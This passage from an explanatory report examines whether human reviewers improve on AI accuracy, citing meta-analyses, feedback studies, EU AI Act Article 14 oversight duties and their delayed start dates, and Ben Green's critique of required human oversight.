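Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with AI 69%. Out of 1,000 reviews, the AI alone would get 270 wrong and people with AI 310, so involving people would add 40 errors. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with AI 90%, so involving people would cut the errors per 1,000 birds from 270 to 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that people who are good at a task are also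 good at judging when to trust the AI.

Two points make the overall shortfall less certain. When the two performers are close, choosing the better one after seeing the results slightly overstates how good it is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

However, a later update suggests the shortfall persists. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. In the comparisons that included the AI working alone, people and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each step, so the exact figure is provisional.

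Poor feedback may explain part of the shortfall. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found only 10 in which any participants were told the right answers as they went along. There was tentative evidence that results were better in those studies, especially when people also saw the AI's explanations. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could be responsible. The company could test this by immediately telling half its reviewers which planted errors they had missed, then checking whether they later caught more than the other half.

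An organisation could also compare the error rates of the AI alone, reviewers alone, and both together on a few hundred records with known answers. If the AI alone makes the fewest errors, having people review every record is hard to justify on grounds of average accuracy. The organisation might still keep the review to catch rare but serious errors, or because the law requires it.

### What Article 14 will require

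The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override or stop them, and remain aware of automation bias.

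These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay first among the changes it advises businesses to prioritise.

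*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can explain automation bias in a manual, but the employer decides that one person will approve 1,000 records in 20 hours. The paper also discusses how hard the awareness requirement will be to enforce.

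Awareness of automation bias is a weak standard, because reviewers can know all about it and still miss 70% of errors. In the flight simulations described earlier, training about the bias didn't reduce omission errors. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. A regulator would learn more from the results of a seeded test than from asking whether staff had taken a course.

### Can required oversight make things worse?

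In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He argued that requiring it anyway can do harm by making a faulty system seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person checking it. Green would instead have an agency justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that its proposed oversight works, with public review before adoption.

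The records example shows how this could happen. A manager who assumes that reviewers still catch 80% of errors would expect one error a week to get past them. About 8.5 wrong records actually go into use, and the review she relied on to approve the system produced most of them. The reviewers may also take the blame. Naito cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for a system without real control over it.

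Defenders of required oversight have some good replies to Green. People do improve on the AI at tasks where they are the better judges, as in the bird example, so Green's pessimism doesn't fit every case. The AI Act also requires risk management and adequate accuracy, so a provider can't legally offer human review as the only safeguard. And someone refused a loan may need a person to hear an appeal. That person is valuable even if they catch few errors in routine review, provided they have the time and authority to change the decision.

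Green's proposal largely answers the objection that an organisation might drop the reviewers and keep the faulty system, because the organisation would have to justify the system first. His argument is most convincing where nobody has measured the catch rate. An organisation can measure it by running a seeded test before adopting a system, and again whenever the system or the workload changes. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors in 1,000 records a week may catch far fewer when they have 3,000 to read.
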